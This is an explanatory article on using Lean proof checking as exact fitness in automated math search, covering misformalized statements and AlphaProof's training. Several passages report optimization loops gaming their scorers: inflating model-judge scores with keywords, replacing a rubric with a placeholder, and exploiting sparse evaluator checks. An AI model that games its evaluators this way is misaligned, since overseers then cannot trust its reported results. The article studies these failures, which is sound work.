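# Using Lean and other proof assistants to replace judged fitness with exact fitness in mathematical search

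## Judged fitness, exact fitness and how Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is software that lets people write definitions, statements and proofs as code and checks every inference. Mathematicians first used proof assistants to be certain that long arguments were correct. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years. A newer use is to filter the output of automated research systems, which now generate more candidate results than anyone can read. A proof assistant can pick out the proved ones without a human reader.

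These systems search by producing many candidates, scoring them, and building on the ones that score best. The score is called the search's research fitness. Judged fitness is the opinion of a person or a language model. Exact fitness is the output of a mechanical check that involves no opinion and gives the same result every time.

### The search loop

Searching for mathematical objects by improving a score is an older idea than language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a graph problem: find a graph on 50 vertices that has as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The score is the number of edges, with a penalty for any triangles or four-cycles. A simple program starts from a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if the score improves. It repeats this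 until no small change helps.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that researchers tried on 67 mathematical problems, runs this loop over computer programs instead of graphs. In each generation, it puts some of the better programs from its population into a language model's prompt, and the model writes altered versions. A deterministic piece of code, the evaluator, then runs and scores each new program, and the high scorers become the parents of the next generation. In the mode the researchers used most, each program is itself a search procedure with a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, and it gets the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

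*AgenticEvolve* (2026) groups AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. These systems differ in how they choose parents and keep the population diverse, but they all use a language model to generate variations and get information about quality from the score.

### A model as the judge

Most research has no evaluator of this kind. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) points out that systems which generate research ideas have no score that a computer can calculate, so their builders select ideas by a language model's ratings or by similarity to later papers. The study avoided this problem by restricting its hypotheses to two benchmarks whose results are all already in a table, but few subjects have such a table.

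Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a model judge for the AI Scientist, a system that writes whole machine-learning papers. Their Automated Reviewer, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, writes five reviews of a paper, then reads them in the role of an area chair and decides whether to accept it. They used its scores to compare versions of their system. Against real conference decisions, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) of 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in an earlier consistency experiment.

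The Automated Reviewer makes different errors from human reviewers, even though their overall results look similar. It accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers accepted 17%. This is the error that matters for a search, because the search keeps whatever passes. The conference had accepted about 35% of the test papers, and at that rate roughly half of the papers the model accepts are ones the conference rejected.

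Judged scores can also change when a paper's substance stays the same. For *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 conference submissions in a single pass, at about $0.25 a paper and with no new experiments. Scores from model reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the edits were stylistic, such as more hedging and more words like "robust". Model scores correlated only weakly with human scores (r = 0.15) but much more strongly with each other (r = 0.49), so adding more model judges to a panel removes less error than adding independent judges would.

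Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, objected that the rewriting prompt had left room for real revisions. They ran ten rounds of review and editing on 984 papers under a prompt that allowed only superficial changes. Scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. When they repeated the review without editing the papers, scores rose for 27% and fell for 28%. Cosmetic editing therefore has a real but small effect, and much of the change in scores is noise. Human reviews are not a reliable standard either, since the correlation between human reviewers was 0.14 in a subsample of the Baumann data.

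### Why selection finds the flaws of a score

An unreliable score does limited damage when someone uses it once. Selection changes that. Write a candidate's score as S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is the scorer's error, and suppose that both vary independently around zero in a bell curve, with variances v for quality and w for error. Among candidates whose score is s, the average error is then

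s × w / (v + w).

If v and w are equal, half of a winner's lead is error. As the search draws more candidates, the top score rises, and so does the error in it. Repeating the process makes this worse, because the next generation consists of variations on the winners and is likely to inherit any trick that raised a parent's score undeservedly.

This is a mechanical version of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target can stop being a good measure. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) connects it to older work on human science, which describes incentives to publish as a "natural selection" for bad research.

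*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which one model rewrote another's instructions and a model judge scored the resulting explanations. The judge favoured certain keywords, and the rewriting loop came to wrap every explanation in them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change. It is clear enough that the loop exploited the judge's errors instead of averaging them out. The report covers only one practitioner's systems, with small test suites and single runs, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

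A search can also exploit a mechanical score. In another of Wahi's loops, the optimizer replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, which made the judge's output unreadable. The scoring code silently filled in a default rating of 3 out of 5 everywhere. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the placeholder version won. Georgiev and colleagues found the same problem in mathematics and called it a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their evaluators tested a global condition, such as whether a function is positive everywhere, only at a discrete set of points, and the search exploited the gaps between them.

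Determinism removes noise and persuasion, but it doesn't close any gap between the property the code tests and the property people want. Where the two properties coincide, E is zero and more search does no harm. The case for Lean is that they coincide almost perfectly when the property people want is the validity of a proof.

### A short theorem in Lean

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, with a small trusted core as a design goal from the beginning. Isabelle, Rocq (until 2025 Coq) and HOL Light are similar systems, but Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. The following theorem comes from Lean's own tutorial, with the names changed:

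```lean
theorem demo (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s) : r ∧ s ∧ r := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hr
  apply And.intro
  exact hs
  exact hr
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two propositions, r and s, and assumes a proof of each, named `hr` and `hs`. The conclusion comes after the last colon, and ∧ means "and". The full statement means that if r and s are true, then "r, and s and r" is true. The lines after `by` are the proof. Each line is a tactic, an instruction for building the proof, and Lean shows which goals remain after it.

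| Step | Goals left |
|---|---|
| start | r ∧ s ∧ r |
| `apply And.intro` | r, and s ∧ r |
| `exact hr` | s ∧ r |
| `apply And.intro` | s, and r |
| `exact hs` | r |
| `exact hr` | none |

`And.intro` builds a proof of "A and B" from a proof of A and a proof of B, so applying it turns one goal into two. `exact` closes a goal with a proof that is already available. If the second line of the proof read `exact hs`, Lean would report an error, because `hs` proves s and the goal at that point is r.

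The tactics only produce a proof term, which here is `fun r s hr hs => ⟨hr, ⟨hs, hr⟩⟩`. This term gives a pair whose first half proves r and whose second half is a pair proving s and r. A shorter script in the same tutorial produces the same term. The kernel, the small core of Lean that decides whether to accept a proof, checks that the term proves the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book about the kernel, describes it as a program with the minimum machinery for building expressions in Lean's logic and checking them. The kernel rejects a wrong term even if the cause is a bug in a tactic or a language model that guessed the whole script, so a search can let an unreliable model write the proofs.

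Proofs of any length tend to arrive in pieces, and Lean has a placeholder for the missing ones:

```lean
theorem demo (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s) : r ∧ s ∧ r := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hr
  sorry
```

Here `sorry` stands in for a proof of s ∧ r. The file compiles, with a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`. A file like this, with some steps proved and others marked `sorry`, is a proof sketch. A search can work on its gaps one at a time.

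It also means that "the code compiles" is too weak a test. The placeholder `sorry` uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, which Lean's documentation says "can be used to prove anything". Lean's editor shows tick marks beside a proved theorem even if some earlier lemma depends on `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals this dependence by listing every axiom a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. According to Lean's reference manual, that list should contain nothing beyond three standard axioms of the logic. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical problems stated in Lean, applies the same rule and counts a solution only if the kernel accepts the proof without forbidden axioms. The systems it tests include AlphaProof, a prover that learns from the results of Lean's checks.

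Lean's verdict is yes or no, so as a fitness function it gives a nearly complete proof the same score as nonsense. AlphaEvolve did best with smooth scores that it could improve gradually. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, for instance, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of the touching ones would have. A search that uses Lean therefore usually needs another signal to guide it toward a proof that Lean accepts.

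### The statement and the proof

Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. People review its contents, and Hales puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A proof can cite any of these theorems instead of proving it again, and the definitions fix what a formal statement means.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how this can go wrong in two lines, in the post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. With the variables renamed, the lines are:

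```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This statement is false, although it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's type of natural numbers, ℕ, includes zero, so x = y = z = 0 with n = 3 is a trivial counterexample, since both sides are 0.

The formal statement, the code that specifies what to prove, still compiles because Lean checks only that it is well formed. It is false, so no proof of it can compile. The intended claim, the assertion that people had in mind, is true, but nothing in Lean compares the two. The formal statement is therefore misformalized. Requiring x, y and z to be positive would make it faithful, which means that it would have the same meaning as the intended claim.

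In a search, a mistake like this one wastes effort because no candidate can ever pass. If the system may also try to prove the negation, it will succeed at once and appear to have refuted Fermat's Last Theorem. A misformalized statement that is true and easier to prove than the intended claim is worse, because the search finds a proof, the kernel accepts it, and the search appears to have succeeded.

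Anyone fluent in Lean would catch the error above, but errors in longer statements are harder to catch. The Xena post mentions a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture, because Mathlib does not yet contain the necessary definitions.

### Where autoformalization enters

Someone has to translate the intended claim from ordinary mathematical language into a formal language, which is called autoformalization when a model does it. (Hales uses the word more broadly, for a model that reads a paper and outputs the complete formal proof.) The statement is usually translated before the search produces its first candidate. The prompts in *Formal Conjectures*, for example, contain the Lean statement of each problem, and the system only has to supply the proof. If the translation is wrong, the error becomes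 part of the fitness function, and the search measures every candidate against the wrong target.

A system that generates its own conjectures in ordinary language has to translate each one into a formal statement during the search, so selection acts on the translations as well as the conjectures. If a mistranslation makes a conjecture easy to prove, its proof passes the same check as the proof of a real theorem, and the system finds it sooner.

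Yamada and colleagues' Automated Reviewer scores a paper separately for soundness, presentation and contribution. Lean's kernel covers part of soundness by checking whether a proof of a fixed formal statement is valid. Someone still has to decide whether that statement expresses the intended claim, whether the result is new and whether it was worth proving.

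## What theory says an accepted proof guarantees

If Lean's kernel is sound (it accepts only correct derivations) and an accepted proof uses only the three permitted axioms, then the formal statement follows from those axioms and the definitions it contains. The first axiom, `propext`, makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The second, `Quot.sound`, makes equivalent objects equal when a construction groups them together. The third, `Classical.choice`, supplies an element of any type that has one, without specifying which. Lean's tutorial calls this last axiom "entirely antithetical to a computational interpretation", so an accepted proof may show that a number exists without giving any way to calculate it.

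These rules assume slightly more than ordinary mathematics, which is usually founded on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Lean's logic was already known to be equiconsistent with ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Equiconsistent means that a contradiction in either system would produce one in the other. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that the two systems also have exactly the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in that language, so a proof of it in Lean means that the extended set theory can prove it too.

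### From the formal statement to the intended claim

The guarantee stops at the formal statement, a limit that Lean's reference manual spells out. Several things have to hold before anyone can call the intended claim proved:

| What has to hold | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Lean's logic is consistent | The comparison with set theory |
| The kernel applies the logic correctly | Independently written kernels that check the same proof |
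| The proof uses only the permitted axioms | `#print axioms` |
| The proof file does not change what the statement means | Comparison with a trusted copy of the statement |
| Every definition in the statement describes the right object | Human review, and test theorems about the definition |
| The statement as a whole matches the intended claim | Human judgement |

A tool called comparator covers the middle of this list. The manual recommends it for any proof that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Someone writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the prover submits a separate solution file. Comparator then checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use, and that the proof needs no extra axioms. In its strictest mode it runs several kernels, so a fault in one of them, which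 has happened, does not determine the result by itself. It cannot detect mistakes in the challenge file.

An accepted proof also doesn't show that a written argument accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and a wrong proof of it. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot instead returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

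### Five kinds of misformalized statement

The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use this theorem to show how small a fatal error can be. With the names changed, their faithful version is:

```lean
theorem max_exists {S : Set ℝ} (hS : IsCompact S) (hne : S.Nonempty)
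    {g : ℝ → ℝ} (hg : ContinuousOn g S) :
    ∃ p ∈ S, ∀ q ∈ S, g q ≤ g p := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". The conclusion is that some point p in S has a value at least as large as that of every point q in S.

Deleting `(hne : S.Nonempty)` gives a statement with a **missing edge case**. The new statement is false for the empty set, which is compact but has no points and so no maximum. Such errors can come from the source text. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of translation into Lean, lists textbook statements that are false as written, such as one about "any proper normal subgroup" that fails for the trivial subgroup. The textbook's author meant to exclude that case but didn't say so.

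A mishandled edge case in a definition can make a theorem trivial. *Formal Conjectures* records an early definition of a group with polynomial growth, which required that products of at most n generators give at most C·nᵈ elements for some constants C and d. The definition included n = 0, where the only element is the identity, so the count is 1 but the bound is 0 unless d = 0. With d = 0 the bound is constant, so only finite groups satisfied the definition. Gromov's theorem says that every group of polynomial growth has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index (nilpotent means close to commutative). Under the early definition, the theorem covered only finite groups, for which it is obvious because the trivial subgroup is nilpotent and has finite index.

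**Contradictory hypotheses** let Lean prove any conclusion at all. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from an olympiad inequality about increasing numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ. The problem also sets aₙ₊₁ = a₁, so that the indices wrap around. The Lean version put the extra term into the increasing sequence:

```lean
(a : Fin (n+1) → ℝ) (inc : StrictMono a) (wrap : a n = a 0)
```

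The first hypothesis makes the last term larger than the first, and the second makes them equal. No sequence of two or more terms satisfies both, so the theorem is vacuously true for such sequences and would remain true if the inequality were replaced by its opposite. One way to detect contradictory hypotheses is to replace the conclusion with `False` and see whether the prover still succeeds.

**Reversed quantifiers** are harder to see. Mohammad and Sheikh's third version of the extreme value theorem keeps every hypothesis and swaps two phrases in the conclusion:

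```lean
∀ q ∈ S, ∃ p ∈ S, g q ≤ g p
```

This means that for each point q there is a point p whose value is at least as large. Choosing p = q proves it. The whole proof is `fun q hq => ⟨q, hq, le_refl (g q)⟩`, and it uses neither compactness nor continuity. The kernel accepts this proof just as it would accept a proof of the faithful version, so a prover reports success in either case.

A **weakened conclusion** leaves out part of what the claim asserts. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems that models translated into Lean, searches for several crude forms. In some files the conclusion is just `True`, and in others it is "P or not P" or "there exists an x" with no condition on x. If the theorem above ended with `∃ p ∈ S, True`, its conclusion would mean only that S has a point, which is already a hypothesis. All of these compile without error.

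The last kind comes from **Lean's conventions for undefined operations**. Every function in Lean must return a value, so Mathlib assigns default values where mathematicians would call the result undefined. For example, 1/0 = 0, as Stanescu and Buzzard (2020) mention in a discussion on the Lean community's chat, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. These conventions do not make the logic inconsistent, and they are useful because rules such as (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c hold without a check that c is not zero, as Doll, Gouezel and colleagues (2023) explain in a later discussion. But Lean can also prove `∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0`, by taking x = 0, although no real number has that property in ordinary mathematics.

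Bastounis and colleagues give a longer example. Let n be the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 always works. Lean's function for the least element, `sInf`, returns 0 for an empty set, so the definition compiles with n = 0. Now let r = 1/(n + 1). Lean proves in one line that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, although r is undefined in the original text.

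### How selection favours wrong statements

The effect of these errors on a search depends on whether they make the target easier or harder to prove. Suppose that a share m of the targets is misformalized, and that the search proves wrong targets at rate a and faithful targets at rate b. Out of N targets, mN are wrong and the search proves maN of them. The other (1 − m)N are faithful and it proves (1 − m)bN. The wrong share among all proved targets is therefore

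ma / (ma + (1 − m)b).

Suppose, with hypothetical values, that m = 5%, a = 50% and b = 2.5%. Out of 1,000 targets, 50 are wrong, and the search proves 25 of those. It also proves about 24 of the 950 faithful ones. About 51% of the proved statements are therefore wrong, although only 5% of the targets were and the kernel checked every proof correctly.

The ratio of wrong to faithful results is m/(1 − m) before the search and a/b times that afterwards. Harder problems lower b. They need not lower a, because a statement that ends in `True` is as easy in algebraic geometry as in school algebra. With a fixed at 50%, the wrong share changes as follows:

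| Rate b for faithful targets | Wrong share if m = 5% | Wrong share if m = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 25% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 21% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 51% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 84% | 50% |

A translator that makes a fifth as many errors is a great help at any given difficulty, but moving to problems that are five times harder roughly cancels the improvement. On open problems b can be close to zero, and the first proofs to arrive then deserve the most suspicion. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures*, who regularly run AlphaProof and other provers on their statements, report that inspecting the resulting proofs and disproofs "primarily reveals misformalizations". In 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao similarly warned about proofs that succeed "on a technicality", particularly when an AI has also written the statement.

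Some misformalized targets are harder to prove than the intended claim, in which case a is less than b and selection reduces the wrong share. If the target is false, a is zero because the search can never prove it. Real collections contain a mixture of errors. In one audit of *Formal Conjectures*, only 3 of 14 unfaithful statements were weaker than the intended claim, while 7 were at least as hard and 4 were unprovable. If the misformalized targets in the illustration had the same mixture, with a proof rate of 50% for the weaker statements and 2.5% for those at least as hard, a would fall to about 12% and the wrong share to about 20%, which is still four times the share among the targets.

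False targets waste effort instead. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to build a Lean library for statistical learning theory, describes three false statements that had survived several rounds of checking by the AI that wrote them. The agent kept reporting `sorry` and proposing ever larger rewrites of the proof until a person found counterexamples. The project now recommends rechecking the statement whenever a `sorry` persists. The same formula applies to a system's disproofs, with a large a, because false targets are the easiest to refute.

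Letting the system retry the translation makes the problem worse. Bastounis and colleagues describe a loop in which a model revises its translation until Lean accepts one. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a wrong statement that is easy to prove. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one such statement is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the faithful version is hard to prove, a loop that stops at the first success will often stop at a wrong statement.

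### Why a yes-or-no verdict gives little guidance

Until a candidate passes the kernel, all candidates score zero, so choosing parents by score is the same as choosing them at random. Until then, the loop does no better than independent guessing. The first runs on 100 open problems from *Formal Conjectures* had modest budgets, and the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and a system combining the two each solved none of the problems. Later efforts solved some of them.

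Without feedback on partial proofs, the number of attempts a search needs grows quickly with the length of the proof. If a proof has ten steps and a guess at each step is right one time in ten, a search that can test only the whole proof needs about ten billion attempts on average. If it could confirm each step before going on, it would need about ten attempts per step, or 100 in total. Real proofs are less tidy, since a valid step can still lead nowhere, but partial credit matters for the same reason.

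One remedy is to rank incomplete proofs. A language model can compare two proof sketches and judge which is more promising, and the search builds on the preferred one. This reintroduces judged fitness and its errors, but the errors do less harm than in a search that has only a judge, because a bad ranking wastes time but cannot get an invalid proof accepted.

The search can also score a sketch by how many of its goals are solved. A sketch that splits a theorem into ten lemmas and proves seven scores higher than one that proves three. Lean checks each proof, so the count is exact, but it may not measure progress. Nine of the lemmas may be trivial and the tenth as hard as the theorem itself, or the tenth may be false. However, the intermediate lemmas only have to be true and imply the theorem, so they don't have to match anyone's intended claim.

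For some problems, the search can prove numerical bounds. In the previous section's problem about graphs on 50 vertices, any valid graph with 100 edges proves that the maximum is at least 100, and one with 101 edges proves a better bound. The score rises gradually, and every value comes with a proof. This works only when the problem contains a number to improve, and better lower bounds alone never show that the last one is the best possible. To show that, the search must find a proof that no valid graph has more edges, instead of another graph.

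### Whether the judgement has only moved

If people still have to judge the statement, a sceptic can say that formal methods have only moved the need for judgement from the proof to the specification, the formal description of what to prove. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay mostly about verifying software, argues that a badly defined concept often makes a proof accidentally trivial, and that trying to prevent this with a more specific statement makes the statement longer. A proof about a nuclear reactor controller, for example, might need a formal model of the compiler, the chip and the temperature inside the reactor. Someone has to review all of that, and the essay suggests that this may be as hard as reviewing the original code.

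Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, replies that the remaining job, checking the translation of the theorem's statement, is far less work than checking its proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, while the statement takes two. Miranda accepts that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

Bastounis and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that software could take over the remaining job completely. They generalize their example of the undefined number to a list of polynomial equations and ask, for each equation, whether the "least n" in the definition exists. No algorithm can answer this in every case, even with an oracle for the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop. So no translator can always know whether a sentence that presupposes such a number has a faithful translation.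 This is a worst-case result, with definitions chosen to encode very hard problems, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary translations fail. A translator can also write the existence of n as an explicit hypothesis, which shows readers the assumption without settling whether n exists.

Miranda's reply is convincing when a statement uses only definitions that many people have already reviewed, such as those in Mathlib, because nobody has to review them again for each theorem. For new definitions, *Formal Conjectures* asks contributors to prove small test theorems, which would fail if a definition mishandled an obvious case. More than a third of its entries are such tests or other basic facts about definitions.

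The reply is weaker for the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, the statement in the company Axiom's formal proof depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib and written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and he considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That reasoning makes sense for errors that leave a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and *a* would be zero. It does not rule out errors that make the list too broad, because the theorem would still be true and the proof could still pass.

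## Training experiments with Lean as the source of reward

Lean's verdicts can be used to train the model that writes proofs, as well as to pick out finished ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to make rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward comes from Lean, nobody has to write or grade the proofs, but someone still has to provide a great many statements for the model to prove.

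### OpenAI's curriculum of statements

A prover learns nothing from a statement so hard that every attempt fails. Programs that learn chess or Go by playing against themselves avoid this problem because their opponent is always as strong as they are, so the task gets harder as they improve. A prover has no opponent, so *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) used a long list of statements of varying difficulty instead. The OpenAI model proved the easy ones, trained on its own proofs, and then went through the list again with a better chance of proving the harder ones.

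They tested this loop on 5,600 inequalities that a program had made by combining well-known ones, up to six layers deep. They retrained one version of the model after every round and used the rounds for another version only to make further attempts. At the deepest level, which had 800 inequalities, the retrained version proved six and the other proved none.

The researchers then translated 327 textbook and contest problems into Lean by hand and added them to the list. On the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 contest problems stated in Lean, the final model proved 34.5% with eight attempts per problem, compared with 29.2% for the previous best system, and 36.6% with 64 attempts. The 41.2% reported in OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) is for the other half of the benchmark. The problems the model proved included two adapted from the International Mathematical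 Olympiad, but according to a footnote, the Lean version of one was much weaker than the original.

The model proved only 100 of the 327 hand-translated statements, which suggested that the list had too few problems of suitable difficulty. Polu and colleagues proposed that machine translation might one day supply more. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, used machine translation to produce millions of statements.

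### AlphaProof's reward and search

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as a player in a one-person game. The game's state is the current hypotheses and remaining goals that Lean displays partway through a proof. A move is one tactic, written as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either a new state or an error.

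Each tactic receives a reward of −1, so a finished proof of ten tactics in a row has a total, or return, of −10. If a tactic splits a goal into several independent subgoals, the return of the split is the lowest return among them, so only the longest branch counts. This favors splits that divide the difficulty evenly. For example, a split into two branches of five tactics each gets −5, while a split into branches of one and nine gets −9, although both contain ten tactics.

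A neural network with 3 billion parameters guides the search. Given a state, it outputs a few tactics to try and a value, which is its estimate of the return from that state. Before any reinforcement learning, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 pairs of states and tactics from human proofs in Mathlib.

The search builds a tree of states. Starting from the original statement, it repeatedly walks down the tree to a state it has not yet expanded, samples six tactics there, and runs them in Lean. On the way down, it chooses the tactic with the highest value of

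Q + c × p × √N / (n + 1).

Q measures how promising the tactic looks. If the search estimates that k tactics remain on a route, Q is 0.99^(k−1), so a tactic that would finish the goal scores 1 and the start of a 50-tactic route scores about 0.61. N counts visits to all tactics from this state, n counts visits to this tactic, p is derived from the probability the network assigns to it, and c grows slowly with the number of visits. The second term is large for tactics the search has rarely tried. The published settings flatten p so much that all six tactics get nearly equal weight, so the network influences the search mainly through which tactics it samples.

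At a split, the search has to prove every subgoal, so it replaces Q with 1 − Q to pick the one that looks hardest. If any subgoal is unprovable, the whole split fails and any time already spent on the easy ones is wasted.

The value estimates give the search graded feedback, which a yes-or-no result can't provide. Because Lean still checks every proof, a wrong estimate only wastes time.

### One goal from start to finish

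A small theorem that Hubert and colleagues use as an illustration says that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". One Lean proof of it is:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The search begins with the whole statement as its only state. The tactic `intro h` turns the assumption into a hypothesis h, a proof of P ∧ Q, and leaves the goal Q ∧ P. Suppose the network's suggestions for this goal include `exact h` and `constructor`. Lean rejects `exact h` because h proves the two halves in the wrong order, and the search discards it. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into Q and P. The search must prove both, and it does so using the second half of h and then the first.

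| State | Tactic | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Q | `exact h.2` | −1 |
| Goal P | `exact h.1` | −1 |
| Goal Q ∧ P | `constructor` | −1 + min(−1, −1) = −2 |
| Whole statement | `intro h` | −1 − 2 = −3 |

Adding up the branches instead would have given −4. A shorter proof uses `simp [h]`, which calls Lean's simplifier and closes Q ∧ P in one tactic, giving the whole statement a return of −2. AlphaProof stops at the first complete proof, so it may not find this one, but training on returns pushes the network toward shorter proofs.

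While the search works on one half of a split, the environment fills the other half with a temporary axiom similar to `sorry`. A bug in this bookkeeping could make an incomplete proof look finished, so the researchers run every completed proof through ordinary Lean as a separate file and check that it uses only the three standard axioms.

The reward measures proof length in tactics, which is a poor guide to how simple or readable a proof is. For an inequality from the 2020 IMO, Hubert and colleagues give a proof with two tactics. The first cites Mathlib's theorem on weighted means, and the second completes the proof with `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for inequalities. Other proofs contain steps that no person would write. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a thread on the Lean community's chat, the mathematician Floris van Doorn noticed that one proof begins with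 an induction on the number 12, with the whole argument in the base case and a trivial induction step. The induction is unnecessary but valid, and the reward penalizes it only slightly.

An exact verdict also holds only for a fixed version of the software. *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025) records that one of the published proofs failed when a reader pasted it into a newer version of Lean, because a tactic had changed. The proof was still correct in the version the researchers had used.

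### From one million problems to 80 million statements

To make AlphaProof's training problems, a version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. There are far more statements than problems because the model wrote several translations of each problem, and the researchers ran improved versions of the model over the same problems again. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning), more than the 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning.

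To train the translator, Lean experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. For about 50 of these they also wrote out their reasoning, and Gemini imitated those examples to produce reasoning for the rest. This gave about 7,000 training examples. The model then retranslated problems that experts had already translated, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the new statements were equivalent to the experts'. Successful translations went into the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

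This use of Lean can accept a wrong translation, because two statements can be equivalent without meaning the same thing. Any two provable statements are equivalent, even if one is about primes and the other about triangles. So if the expert's statement is an easy theorem and the new translation is trivially true, the pair can pass. Giving AlphaProof a small compute budget reduces this risk for hard problems, because it then cannot prove the expert's statement by itself, but the risk remains for easy ones.

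About three Lean experts also judged one translation of each of 50 IMO problems and 50 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Before the 2024 IMO, the translator got 60% of the IMO problems and 64% of the Putnam problems right. It got 81% of the IMO algebra problems right, but only 33% of the combinatorics problems. Each translation had been selected from several attempts by majority voting and quick tests for statements that were too easy to prove or disprove. AlphaProof learned from statements produced this way, even though an error rate of about 40% would be unacceptable in a set of target statements.

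### Practice statements and target statements

Practice statements don't have to be faithful to the original problem, unlike target statements, whose proofs someone will read as proofs of the intended claim. Hubert and colleagues argue that every Lean statement that compiles is a valid exercise, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it and Lean will check the attempt correctly.

The faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero is useless as a target, but as practice it teaches AlphaProof to refute a general claim by substituting small values, a sound technique that works on other problems. The network learns which tactics close which goals, whether or not the statement matches Fermat's claim.

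A program called the matchmaker assigns AlphaProof its tasks, and in half of them the goal is to disprove the statement. Disproving a statement means proving its negation, so Lean checks disproofs the same way it checks proofs. Without disproofs, a false statement would look just like a very hard one. False statements would then keep using the largest search budgets, because the matchmaker raises the budget after recent failures, from 250 simulations (passes down the tree) to as many as 16,000.

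The matchmaker also changes how often each statement comes up:

| Record of the statement | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| New, rarely tried, or solved in only some recent attempts | 1 |
| Still unsolved after repeated attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

AlphaProof drops false statements from its training list after one disproof, and trivial ones almost disappear. Selection thus removes the easy misformalized statements that an ordinary search would bring to the top of its results, and the remaining effort goes to statements that AlphaProof can solve only sometimes. Only successful proofs and disproofs update the network, while failed attempts affect only the matchmaker's records.

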